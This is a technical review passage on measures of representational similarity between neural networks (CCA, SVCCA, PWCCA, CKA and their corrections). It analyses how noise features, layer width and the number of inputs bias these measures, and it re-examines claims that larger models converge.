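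Researchers also disagree about how much the assumption of minimality leaves out. Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks have few minimal solutions, so networks that solve them should converge. Theiss and colleagues reply that networks with spare capacity need not converge, because the range of possible implementations need not narrow when models grow along with the difficulty of their tasks. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to establish whether learned networks, artificial or biological, are close enough to minimal for their theorems to apply.

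## How much added features change CCA and linear regression

Bansal and colleagues object to both CCA and CKA, but they claim only that the thousand random coordinates in their example would lower CKA. CCA between the original layer and its enlarged copy stays at exactly 1. CCA has trouble when both networks have noise of their own, which lowers its score, and when unrelated networks are compared on few inputs, which raises it.

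### Noise in one copy

CCA depends only on the span of each representation, which is the set of all weighted sums of its features. Appending noise columns $Z$ to $X$ enlarges the span without removing anything. Giving the noise columns zero weight recovers every direction in $X$ from $[X\;Z]$, so all 512 canonical correlations equal 1. Their average, taken over the smaller width of 512, is also 1. Neither the variance of the noise nor the spread of variance in $X$ affects this result, so CCA is 1 in all four cases where CKA ranged from 0.11 to 0.96.

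CCA still reaches 1 because, by convention, its average leaves out the thousand directions that have no counterpart in the smaller representation. Kornblith and colleagues show that mean squared CCA equals the CKA of the two orthonormal bases multiplied by $\sqrt{d_Y/d_X}$, where $d_X$ is the smaller width and $d_Y$ the larger. Without that factor the score would be $\sqrt{512/1512}=0.58$, the same as CKA gives when all features have equal variance.

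Redundant copies of a feature don't affect CCA, because a copy adds nothing to the span of the features. An irrelevant feature that two networks share affects it very little. For example, adding the same brightness unit to two unrelated layers of 512 features creates one perfect correlation out of 513, which raises the CCA score by 0.002 however strongly the unit responds. The same unit could raise CKA to 0.5.

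### Noise in both networks

Suppose two networks contain the same $d$ features, and each also has $m$ noise features of its own. With many inputs, $d$ of the canonical correlations equal 1 and the other $m$ equal 0. Both the mean and the mean square are then

$$\frac{d}{d+m},$$

or $512/1512=0.34$ in the running example. CKA gave the same 0.34 for equal-variance layers, but there the result depended on how strong the noise was. For CCA, noise with a hundredth of the variance does just as much harm, because it occupies just as many directions. Averaging over repeated presentations, which quickly restores CKA when the noise varies from one presentation to the next, therefore leaves this score at 0.34 unless it removes the noise completely.

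A limited number of inputs pushes the score back up. Centering leaves $n-1$ dimensions across inputs, and the shared features occupy $d$ of them. The two sets of noise directions lie in the remaining $n-1-d$ dimensions, where they overlap by chance. The expected mean squared CCA is

$$\frac{1}{d+m}\left(d+\frac{m^2}{n-1-d}\right),$$

which comes to 0.41 with 10,000 inputs and 0.78 with 2,000. A researcher with 2,000 inputs might take 0.78 as a sign that CCA had mostly ignored the noise, when in fact chance overlap between the two sets of noise accounts for more than half of the score.

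### The chance floor

The chance floor is the average score of two unrelated representations. To derive it for CCA, write the sum of squared canonical correlations as $\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2$. This adds up, for each of the $d_X$ perpendicular unit columns of $Q_X$, the share of its squared length that lies within the span of $Y$. If $Y$ consists of Gaussian noise, its span is equally likely to point anywhere in the $n-1$ available dimensions, so the expected share is $d_Y/(n-1)$. The sum is then $d_Xd_Y/(n-1)$ on average, and dividing by the smaller width gives

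$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mean squared CCA}]=\frac{\max(d_X,d_Y)}{n-1},$$

as long as neither width exceeds $n-1$. With 2,000 inputs, going from 512 to 1,512 features raises the floor from 0.26 to 0.76. It is enough for one of the two representations to grow, because only the larger width appears in the formula.

*Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) reviews the exact joint distribution of the squared correlations for independent Gaussian data, known since 1939. This distribution depends only on the two widths and the number of inputs, not on the covariance within each dataset. The CCA floor therefore does not depend on how evenly a layer's variance is spread, unlike the floor of uncorrected CKA. The distribution also gives the ordinary mean of the correlations, which has a higher floor than the mean square because squaring shrinks small correlations.

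| Comparison | Mean squared CCA, many inputs | Mean squared CCA, 10,000 inputs | Mean squared CCA, 2,000 inputs | Mean CCA, 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ with $[X\;Z]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same 512 features, separate noise in each | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated, 512 features each | 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated, 1,512 features each | 0 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With 2,000 inputs, two networks that share all of their original features score 0.78 and two that share none score 0.76. The individual correlations do little to distinguish these cases. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that when the widths of two layers add up to more than the available dimensions, their spans must intersect, and the number of correlations equal to exactly 1 is the excess. Two layers of 1,512 features in 1,999 dimensions therefore have 1,025 perfect correlations, whether or not they have 512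 features in common. Even when the spans need not intersect, the largest correlation can be high for unrelated layers. It is about 0.87 for two such layers of 512 features on 2,000 inputs.

Noise can therefore make partly similar networks look more alike. If $W$ is no wider than $X$ and the two have a mean squared CCA of $R^2$, appending $m$ noise columns to $X$ changes the expected score to

$$R^2+(1-R^2)\,\frac{m}{n-1-d}.$$

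A score of 0.50 on 2,000 inputs becomes 0.84. On 10,000 inputs it becomes 0.55.

Early users of CCA knew that width affected their scores. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) tested whether wider networks learn more similar representations. To keep width itself from influencing the answer, they compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer of every network. This kept the floor on the similarity score constant, so the floor can't explain why wider networks still came out more similar.

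In convolutional networks, the layout of the data can matter more than the choice of measure. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to turn a convolutional layer into a matrix. The first treats every position in every image as a row, and the second treats every position in every channel as a feature. For 10,000 images and a layer with 512 channels on a 4-by-4 grid, the first layout has 160,000 rows and 512 columns, with a nominal floor of 0.003. The second has 10,000 rows and 8,192 columns, with a floor of 0.82. The first floor is somewhat too low because neighboring positions in an image are not independent, but it would still be much smaller than the second after correction.

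### When the width reaches the number of inputs

The floor reaches 1 when the wider representation has $n-1$ linearly independent features. Its span then contains every centered column, so it can fit any other centered representation perfectly. In the running example with 2,000 inputs, adding another 487 noise columns would raise the floor to 1.

The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues extends this to every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with $n$ rows, $p\ge n$ columns and rank $n$. Adding $p-n$ suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $XA=Y$, so an invariant measure must give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third representation. If the columns are centered, the same argument applies once the rank reaches $n-1$.

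Summarizing the correlations differently cannot avoid this, because the theorem depends only on the invariance. The theorem also applies to the predictor side of linear predictivity, because invertible linear maps of the predictor's features don't change the score. Collecting more inputs may not be enough, since Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than their training sets have examples. Some correlations must also be perfect even when there are too many inputs for the theorem to apply. For two layers of 1,512 features each, this happens with fewer than 3,025 inputs, about twice the theorem's limit.

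### Dropping the quiet directions: SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. They argued that many low-variance directions in a layer are mostly noise, so SVCCA removes the directions that account for the last 1 percent of the variance before running CCA.

The SVCCA paper uses three representations to motivate the method's first step. $A$ has 50 dimensions, $B$ has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and $C$ has the same 50 plus 150 that are useful. CCA gives the same result for $A$ with $B$ as for $A$ with $C$. If the noise in $B$ is faint, this step removes it, leaving 50 directions in $B$ and 200 in $C$. Only these counts distinguish the two cases, because the SVCCA score averages over the smaller width and is still 1 for both.

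SVCCA also fails to remove noise unless the noise is faint. In the running example, if the original features all have variance 1, SVCCA removes all thousand noise columns only when their standard deviation is below about 0.07. At 0.1, it keeps nearly half of them. It always keeps a useless unit with high variance, even if there is only one.

When the noise has more variance than some of the original directions, SVCCA discards those directions before it discards any noise. Suppose that 20 directions of $X$ have a variance of about 25 each and the other 492 have 0.03 each, which gives a participation ratio of 21. SVCCA keeps 342 directions of $X$ on its own. Appending a thousand noise columns of variance 1 triples the total variance, and so triples the amount that SVCCA may discard, which is 1 percent of the total. SVCCA then drops all 492 low-variance directions of $X$ and keeps every noise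 column. Only 20 of the 342 directions still have a match in the enlarged copy, so the score between $X$ and that copy falls to 0.06 with many inputs, whereas plain CCA would return 1.

The result depends on the threshold rule. The main text of the SVCCA paper applies the 99 percent threshold to variance, but its appendix applies it to the sum of singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The appendix's rule keeps many more low-variance directions and gives about 0.88 in the same example. A published SVCCA score is hard to reproduce unless the paper states which rule was used.

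### Weighting by size: PWCCA

Morcos and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a gradual weighting. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction in $X$, expressed as a column of unit length, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th feature, then

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|.$$

Because the weights come from only one of the representations, exchanging $X$ and $Y$ can change the score.

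Kornblith and colleagues found that PWCCA becomes linear predictivity from $Y$ to $X$ if one squares both the dot products and the correlations in its formula, provided $X$ has no more features than $Y$. When two networks share 512 features of average variance 1 and each has 1,000 noise features of its own, this squared version equals the fraction of variance that the shared features carry. That fraction is 0.98 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.34 if it is 1, and 0.05 if it is 3. Plain CCA gives 0.34 in all three cases. PWCCA itself gives different numbers from the squared version but depends on noise strength in the same way.

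Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA's weighting on artificial data. They built a matrix with 2,000 inputs as rows and 200 columns, of which $k$ held standard normal signal and the rest held noise. For the second matrix, they rotated the signal and drew new noise. As $k$ decreased from 199 to 20, the unweighted mean CCA correlation fell steeply, PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA was in between.

This outcome depends on the scale of the noise. The signal has variance 1, while the noise distribution is written as $\mathcal{N}(0,0.1)$. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the 20 signal columns carry 92 percent of the variance in the matrix. If it is the variance, they carry 53 percent. Had the noise been as strong as the signal, they would have carried 10 percent, and weighting by size could not have distinguished them from the noise. The experiment confirms that PWCCA discounts weak noise, which follows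 from the formula. Morcos and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that noise in real networks is typically weaker than the signal, and cite the success of compression methods that delete small weights. But small weights do not imply small activations, since a unit can vary a great deal and still have outgoing weights near zero.

Their evidence from real training is more informative. They compared layers of convolutional image classifiers and recurrent language models at many points in training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had leveled off. They also compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training and picked out the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions stayed in the layer for the rest of training, while the worst-matched soon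 became uncorrelated with it.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network does not need. That is plausible, but the network could also be using these directions if later layers adjust as they drift. Deleting them and measuring the loss in accuracy would distinguish these possibilities. The selection also relied on stability, so the experiment supports weighting directions by how early they settle at least as much as weighting them by size.

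### Whether size can identify use

In a small example, two networks share one useful unit with standard deviation 1, and each has its own useless unit with standard deviation 3 and no outgoing weight. Mean CCA is 0.50, but PWCCA is 0.25 because it gives the useless units three quarters of the weight in its average. Dividing the useless activations by 30 raises PWCCA to 0.91 without changing either network's output.

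PWCCA can also overstate similarity. Suppose the networks share only a useless unit with standard deviation 1, and each relies on a different useful unit with standard deviation 0.1, which the next layer amplifies with large weights. PWCCA is again 0.91, although the networks share nothing that either uses. The variance of a direction doesn't determine whether the network uses it, because the next layer can rescale it.

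In practice, training might still make the relevant directions high in variance, because separately trained networks tend to share their highest-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers and found about ten shared directions in the next-to-last layer, and the dataset has ten classes. This is encouraging for SVCCA and PWCCA, but two networks may also share a high-variance direction because the images themselves vary along it.

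Raghu and colleagues came closer to testing which directions a network uses. They projected the activations of a 512-unit layer onto 25 directions and found that the network, without retraining, classified images almost as accurately as before. Most of the layer's directions were therefore dispensable for that task. They chose the 25 by running SVCCA against a second network and ranking the results, and used variance only for the initial cutoff. The experiment therefore supports agreement between networks as a sign of usefulness more than it supports variance.

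SVCCA and PWCCA, the repaired versions of CCA, also did poorly when Kornblith and colleagues tested whether each measure could match the layers of one convolutional network to the corresponding layers of another. SVCCA was right at most 15 percent of the time and PWCCA 11 percent, against 99 percent for linear CKA. Unweighted mean CCA was right only 1.4 percent of the time, well below the roughly 11 percent expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic. Differences in width are a likely cause, since a wide layer scores high by chance with every other layer. In Transformer networks with layers of equal width, PWCCA matched 87 to 96 percent of layers correctly and beat linear CKA at three of the four points where the researchers recorded activations.

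These measures differ in how much weight they give high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues connect several of them with a formula that gives a direction with variance $\lambda$ the weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero for both representations gives CCA, making it very large for both gives CKA, and making it very large for one and zero for the other gives linear regression. Intermediate values suppress directions whose variance is far below $\kappa$, much as SVCCA does but without a sharp cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using intermediate values for exploratory work, because the meaning of "similarity" then depends on a setting that someone has to choose.

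### The two directions of linear predictivity

Noise affects linear predictivity differently depending on which representation contains it. A regression from the padded layer $[X\;Z]$ to the clean layer $X$ gives every noise column a coefficient of zero and reproduces $X$ exactly, so $R^2([X\;Z]\to X)=1$.

Predicting the padded layer from the clean one means that $X$ has to account for the noise as well. It can do so only through chance correlations, which explain an expected $d/(n-1)$ of each noise column. If $T$ is the total variance of $X$ and $s^2$ the variance of each noise column, then

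$$R^2(X\to[X\;Z])\approx\frac{T+ms^2\,\frac{d}{n-1}}{T+ms^2}.$$

In the running example, this is 0.34 with many inputs, 0.37 with 10,000 and 0.51 with 2,000. As the noise grows, the score approaches $d/(n-1)$. Qian and Pehlevan obtain the same limit, written as $k/P$, for a reference network whose activity occupies $k$ dimensions over $P$ rows. With three dimensions and 3,200 rows, the limit is less than 0.001.

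Some studies average the regression scores from the two directions to get a symmetric score. With many inputs, this average would be 0.67 for a layer and its padded copy. The separate scores show that one representation contains the other and also has much additional variance, which the average alone does not show.

Padding a layer with irrelevant features can't lower its score for predicting the clean layer. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalized how well the new network predicts the reference network. A network can lower that score only by changing what a linear readout can recover from its activity. On a task that required adding up one of two signals, networks trained in the usual way predicted one another almost perfectly. The first penalized network predicted them much less well, and it solved the task with oscillating activity instead of the steady states the others used.

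They added a small ridge term, which discourages large regression coefficients, to keep the calculation numerically stable. In principle, a network could exploit this by shrinking its activations along the old solution's directions until the regression mostly ignores them. With their settings and 3,200 rows, though, the typical activation along those directions would have to fall to about 0.0006 before the similarity penalty dropped to a quarter of its maximum.

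They add that CCA would also close the original loophole, though it takes slightly more computation. This is true in their derivation, where the reference occupies exactly $k$ dimensions. But a real reference network with 128 units may also have faint activity in the remaining directions, and mean CCA counts each of them equally. If the new network preserves three strong dimensions and loses 125 faint ones, mean CCA is about 0.02 with many inputs. Linear predictivity remains close to 1 because it weights directions by their variance in the reference.

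### Why the score needs new inputs

Linear regression has the same weakness as CCA when the representation with the added features is the predictor. On the $n$ inputs used for fitting, a predictor with $q$ columns of pure noise explains an expected fraction $q/(n-1)$ of the variance in any target. The thousand noise features therefore can't lower the score, but they can raise it even though they are unrelated to the target.

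Suppose $X$ truly explains 80 percent of the variance in another network's layer, so a regression with unlimited inputs would score 0.80. For Gaussian features, the expected scores with and without the added noise are approximately as follows.

| Predictor | Inputs used for fitting | Score on the same inputs | Score on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$, 512 features | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| $[X\;Z]$, 1,512 features | 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
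| $X$, 512 features | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| $[X\;Z]$, 1,512 features | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

On the inputs used for fitting, the noise appears to improve the match. On new inputs, the coefficients fitted to noise add errors, and the score falls. Testing on new inputs therefore keeps useless features from making representations look more similar than they are, but the features can still make them look less similar. Five-fold cross-validation lowers the expected score in the last row further, to about −2.7, because each fit uses only 1,600 of the 2,000 inputs. At that score, the regression predicts much less accurately than the target's mean would.

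*On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for CCA in simulated data with a known correlation. Scores on the fitted data were too high, and cross-validated scores were too low by a similar amount. The error depended mainly on the number of samples per feature, counting the features of both datasets. Studies linking brain scans to behavior typically have about five samples per feature. Two layers of 512 features compared on 2,000 inputs have about two, and adding a thousand noise features to each layer reduces this to 0.7.

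*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, a replication study in psychiatry, reports canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between brain connectivity and clinical symptoms, but both dropped to about zero on held-out patients. The analysis had roughly 1.3 subjects per variable, and its 150 connectivity features had been chosen from some 30,000 because they correlated with symptoms in the same patients. Selecting units for their resemblance to another network before computing CCA is the same mistake, so the selection also has to be done without the test inputs.

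More inputs shrink both errors. Without them, a ridge penalty can recover much of what the noise obscures, provided one chooses its strength using inputs outside the final test. The penalty breaks the invariance to invertible linear maps, so the width theorem no longer applies. But it shrinks coefficients most along the predictor's low-variance directions, so it works best when the noise is weaker than the signal.

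## Correcting for similarity that arises by chance

CKA and CCA both give unrelated layers a positive score by chance, and this score rises as irrelevant features make the layers wider. Researchers can correct for this algebraically or by comparing the score with what shuffled inputs produce. When irrelevant features lower the score between similar layers, neither method restores it.

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

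When two layers are unrelated, the covariances between their features are positive as often as negative, but CKA's numerator squares them, so they cannot cancel. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for independent features of variance 1, the squares add up to $d_Xd_Y/(n-1)$ on average. With 512 features in each layer and 2,000 inputs, that is about 131. CKA divides this by the sum obtained when a layer is compared with itself, which is about 643 for both layers, so unrelated layers score about 0.20.

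For Gaussian features in general, the same approximation as before gives a floor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}(X)\right)\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}(Y)\right)}}.$$

When all $d$ features in both layers are independent and equally strong, the participation ratio equals $d$ and the floor is $d/(n+d)$. For $d = 500$, adding 1,000 noise features to each layer raises the floor from 0.20 to 0.43 at 2,000 inputs, and from 0.05 to 0.13 at 10,000. If only one layer gets the noise, the floor at 2,000 inputs is 0.30. The floor is much lower for layers dominated by a few directions. With a participation ratio of 20, it is 0.01 before the noise is added and 0.07 after.

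Width also inflates the scores of layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two layers in which each feature mixes a shared signal with private noise. As the layers widen and the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 however weak the signal is. If the true CKA is 0.25, the CKA measured on 2,000 inputs would be about 0.40 with 512 features and about 0.57 with 1,512.

### Debiased CKA

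Most of the floor comes from the large diagonal entries that any two similarity tables have in common. Debiased CKA removes these entries in four steps:

1. Compute the tables $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$.
2. Set every diagonal entry of both tables to zero.
3. Correct the remaining entries so that each row and column sums to zero without its diagonal entry. If $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ and $g$ the sum of the whole table, entry $(i,j)$ of $K$ becomes

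$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{g}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

4. Take the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, leaving the diagonals at zero.

For the cats and trucks, step 2 leaves a table with −2 for each pair of pictures that differ in both animal and brightness, and 0 elsewhere. Every row sums to −2 and the whole table to −8, so step 3 adds 2/3 to each off-diagonal entry, which gives each row two entries of 2/3 and one of −4/3. The method can break down with so few inputs. If the layer also has the third unit used earlier, with activations (1, −1, −1, 1), all four pictures are equally far apart. The corrected table contains only zeros, so the cosine is undefined.

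Anything like this is unlikely with many inputs. The sum of products of corrected entries, divided by $n(n-3)$, is an unbiased estimate of the numerator that CKA would have with unlimited inputs. The same correction gives unbiased estimates of the two terms under the square root in the denominator. The resulting ratio still has a small bias and can be slightly negative.

Alex Murphy and colleagues tested debiased CKA on random numbers in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with unrelated matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. According to the floor formula, uncorrected CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, and it can't go higher unless the fixed matrix also gains features. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

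They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. The scans contained an average of 997 measurement points in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 112 in a face-selective area. If the points were independent, that difference alone would make V1's chance score against a given network layer about twice the face area's. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher when scans were matched with the right pictures than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled scans. For correctly matched scans its scores were small, but they showed the known pattern of early visual areas resembling early network layers and later areas resembling later ones.

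Murphy and colleagues also noticed that uncorrected CKA gave different values for shuffled scans than for random numbers of the same shape. They suggest that CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain activity. The floor formula offers a simpler explanation, which is that shuffling the rows leaves a recording's participation ratio unchanged, while independent random numbers have a much higher one.

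### When only some features are recorded

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA is zero on random matrices because it corrects for the limited number of inputs. When the true similarity is above zero, the score still depends on how many features are recorded, so a zero on random matrices does not show that debiased CKA is independent of width.

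Suppose a researcher records $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ neurons from two large populations whose participation ratios are $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$. If each neuron's variance is normalized, debiased CKA is on average about

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}.$$

Two identical populations with a participation ratio of 300 would score 0.40 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. Collecting more inputs doesn't reduce the error, because it comes from the neurons that weren't recorded.

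This matters mainly for brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network. It also affects studies that control for width by drawing the same number of units from every network, as Morcos and colleagues did for CCA. Sampling units this way would introduce a new error with debiased CKA. Two identical layers with a participation ratio of 100 would score only 0.56 if one drew 128 units separately from each.

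The error enters through the denominator, where CKA compares a layer with itself and therefore also compares each feature with itself. Chun and colleagues leave out those pairs. If $S(x_a,x_b)$ is the debiased numerator for two single features, their estimate of the self-comparison is

$$\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}S(x_a,x_b).$$

With many inputs, this is the average squared covariance between two different features. We call the version of CKA that uses it feature-corrected CKA.

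Chun and colleagues tested feature-corrected CKA on electrode recordings from two monkeys, covering V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and IT. When they split the electrodes in one area into two groups, the true similarity between the groups should have been 1. Debiased CKA was far below 1 and varied with the number of electrodes, while feature-corrected CKA stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected similarity was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. The similarity between image classifiers and the monkeys' visual areas also fell from V1 to IT, by a similar proportion, so relative to the similarity between the monkeys, the classifiers were about equally close to all three areas.

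*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains this error by examining individual principal directions. With few neurons, the sample's principal directions differ from the population's. Strong directions remain largely intact, but a direction below a certain strength mixes with the others and almost no longer overlaps with its original. CKA and CCA depend on these overlaps, so both come out too low.

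Kang and colleagues try to reverse the process for a recording compared with a fully observed network. They assume that the population's variances follow a power law, estimate its exponent from the sample, and calculate how much each sampled direction should overlap with each original one. They then search for the population overlaps that best explain the measured ones. This works only for the first few directions, because information about the rest is lost. The power law must also be roughly right, whereas the method of Chun and colleagues assumes nothing about the spectrum.

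### Null calibration

Algebraic corrections need a new derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure. It shuffles the rows of one representation, which preserves its width, variances and internal correlations, but means that its rows no longer correspond to the same inputs as the other representation's rows. The scores after shuffling therefore show what the measure gives when the two representations are unrelated.

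For one pair of layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times with new random shuffles.
3. Put all $K+1$ scores in order, including $s$, and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the critical value $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
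4. Report

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the critical value scores 0. For example, if the raw score is 0.50 and the critical value is 0.43, the calibrated score is 0.12. If the layers are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5 percent of the time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for CKA on an older graphics card. Calibrating CKA is fast because shuffling only rearranges a table that the program has already computed.

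Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even when the layers are unrelated, this maximum tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, which gives deeper networks an advantage. To correct for this, one shuffles the inputs in the same way for all layers of the second network, recomputes every score, and records the maximum. Repeating this over many shuffles gives a distribution of maxima from which to set the critical value. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the search still selects pairs that score high by chance.

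The effect of the search depends on the layers. In the running example, with 512 independent features in one layer and 1,512 in the other, scores from different shuffles vary by only about 0.0005, so searching a thousand similar pairs would raise the floor by less than 0.002. When layers differ in participation ratio, the search can do more harm because it tends to select the pair with the highest floor.

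Gröger and colleagues tested calibrated scores on unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features. The scores stayed at zero for every measure they tried, including with heavy-tailed distributions. They also tested the search for the most similar pair of layers, using two unrelated synthetic models with between 2 and 128 layers and eight times as many features as inputs. At that ratio, unrelated data already has an average CKA of 0.89. The raw maximum rose further as the number of layers increased, but the calibrated maximum did not.

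The guarantee requires that any input could be swapped with any other if the layers were unrelated. This condition fails when the rows come in groups, such as positions within one image or frames of one video, and one then has to shuffle whole images or videos instead of individual rows.

For CKA, calibration usually gives nearly the same answer as debiasing. Let $c$ be the sum of squared true covariances between the layers, let $A$ and $B$ be their sums of squared eigenvalues, and let $t_X$ and $t_Y$ be their squared total variances divided by $n$. If $s_0$ is the average shuffled score, then for Gaussian features

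$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{(A+t_X)(B+t_Y)}-\sqrt{t_Xt_Y}}\le\frac{c}{\sqrt{AB}}.$$

The right-hand side is the value CKA would have with unlimited inputs, and debiased CKA is an estimate of that value. The two sides are equal when the layers have the same participation ratio. Otherwise, the calibrated score is lower. With 1,024 inputs and participation ratios of 5 and 500, the calibrated score is about 15 percent too low.

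### Do larger models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models increases with their size. Larger models are also wider and deeper, which raises the similarity expected by chance and would produce a similar trend.

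The reanalysis followed the original setup, with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Layers had between 0.19 and 8 features per input. For independent features, the floor would be 0.16 for two layers at the lower end of this range and 0.89 for two at the upper end. For each pair of models, Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers and measured how closely it tracked the language model's capability.

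They also used mutual nearest neighbors, a measure that gives unrelated representations a much lower score. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each representation and computes the fraction that appear in both lists, then averages this fraction over all inputs. For unrelated representations, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, or about 0.01 with ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, however wide the layers are.

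| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw score | Correlation with capability, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Chance similarity therefore explains much of the rise in CKA with model capability, but almost none of the rise in neighbor overlap. Network width barely raises the chance level of debiased CKA, but its raw scores still rose with capability. That trend disappeared only when calibration also accounted for the search over layers.

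All 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance under both kinds of measure, so the models have something in common besides their neighbors. Gröger and colleagues did not find clear growth in CKA with scale, though this is uncertain because the correlation was 0.45 rather than zero and the two versions of CKA disagree after calibration. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

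However, mutual nearest neighbors differs from CKA both in comparing only small neighborhoods and in ignoring how far apart the neighbors are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by building a minimum spanning tree for each representation and counting the links that two trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. This measure covers the whole dataset but, like mutual nearest neighbors, ignores exact distances.

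On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, tree overlap also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighborhoods. The tree is a weak test of that claim, though, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. These make up at least half of its links, so some of the agreement between the two measures results from how the tree is constructed.

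They then also required distances to agree. A link shared by the two representations, with rescaled lengths $a$ and $b$, counted as $\exp(-|\log a-\log b|/\tau)$ instead of 1. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts as 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$. Scores fell to about 6 percent of their original level at $\tau=0.01$ for both neighbors and trees. Some drop was inevitable under this rule, so it is more informative that the rise in scores with model size also faded as the rule became stricter.

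Useless features could produce part of this pattern. If two networks share all their useful features but each adds its own noise, exact distances no longer match, though some nearest neighbors stay the same. Noise also reduces neighbor overlap, even though that measure has a low floor. In the running example with 20 equally strong directions and 2,000 inputs, an input's 10th and 20th nearest neighbors differ by about 40 in squared distance. Adding a thousand noise columns of average variance changes each squared distance by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 90, so many inputs get new neighbors.

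### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Shuffling does not correct for missing features. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, accept that setting the zero point by shuffling has exposed overconfident claims, but object that it does not remove sampling bias. A shuffled pair is missing the same features as the true pair, so shuffling can show how high scores get by chance, but not how much the unrecorded features have lowered the true pair's score.

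They also prove that no correction can make CKA fully unbiased when the features are a random sample. Suppose every feature in one population follows the same wave, $\varphi_1$. In the other, a feature follows $\varphi_1$ with probability $p$ and an unrelated wave, $\varphi_2$, otherwise. The true CKA is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}.$$

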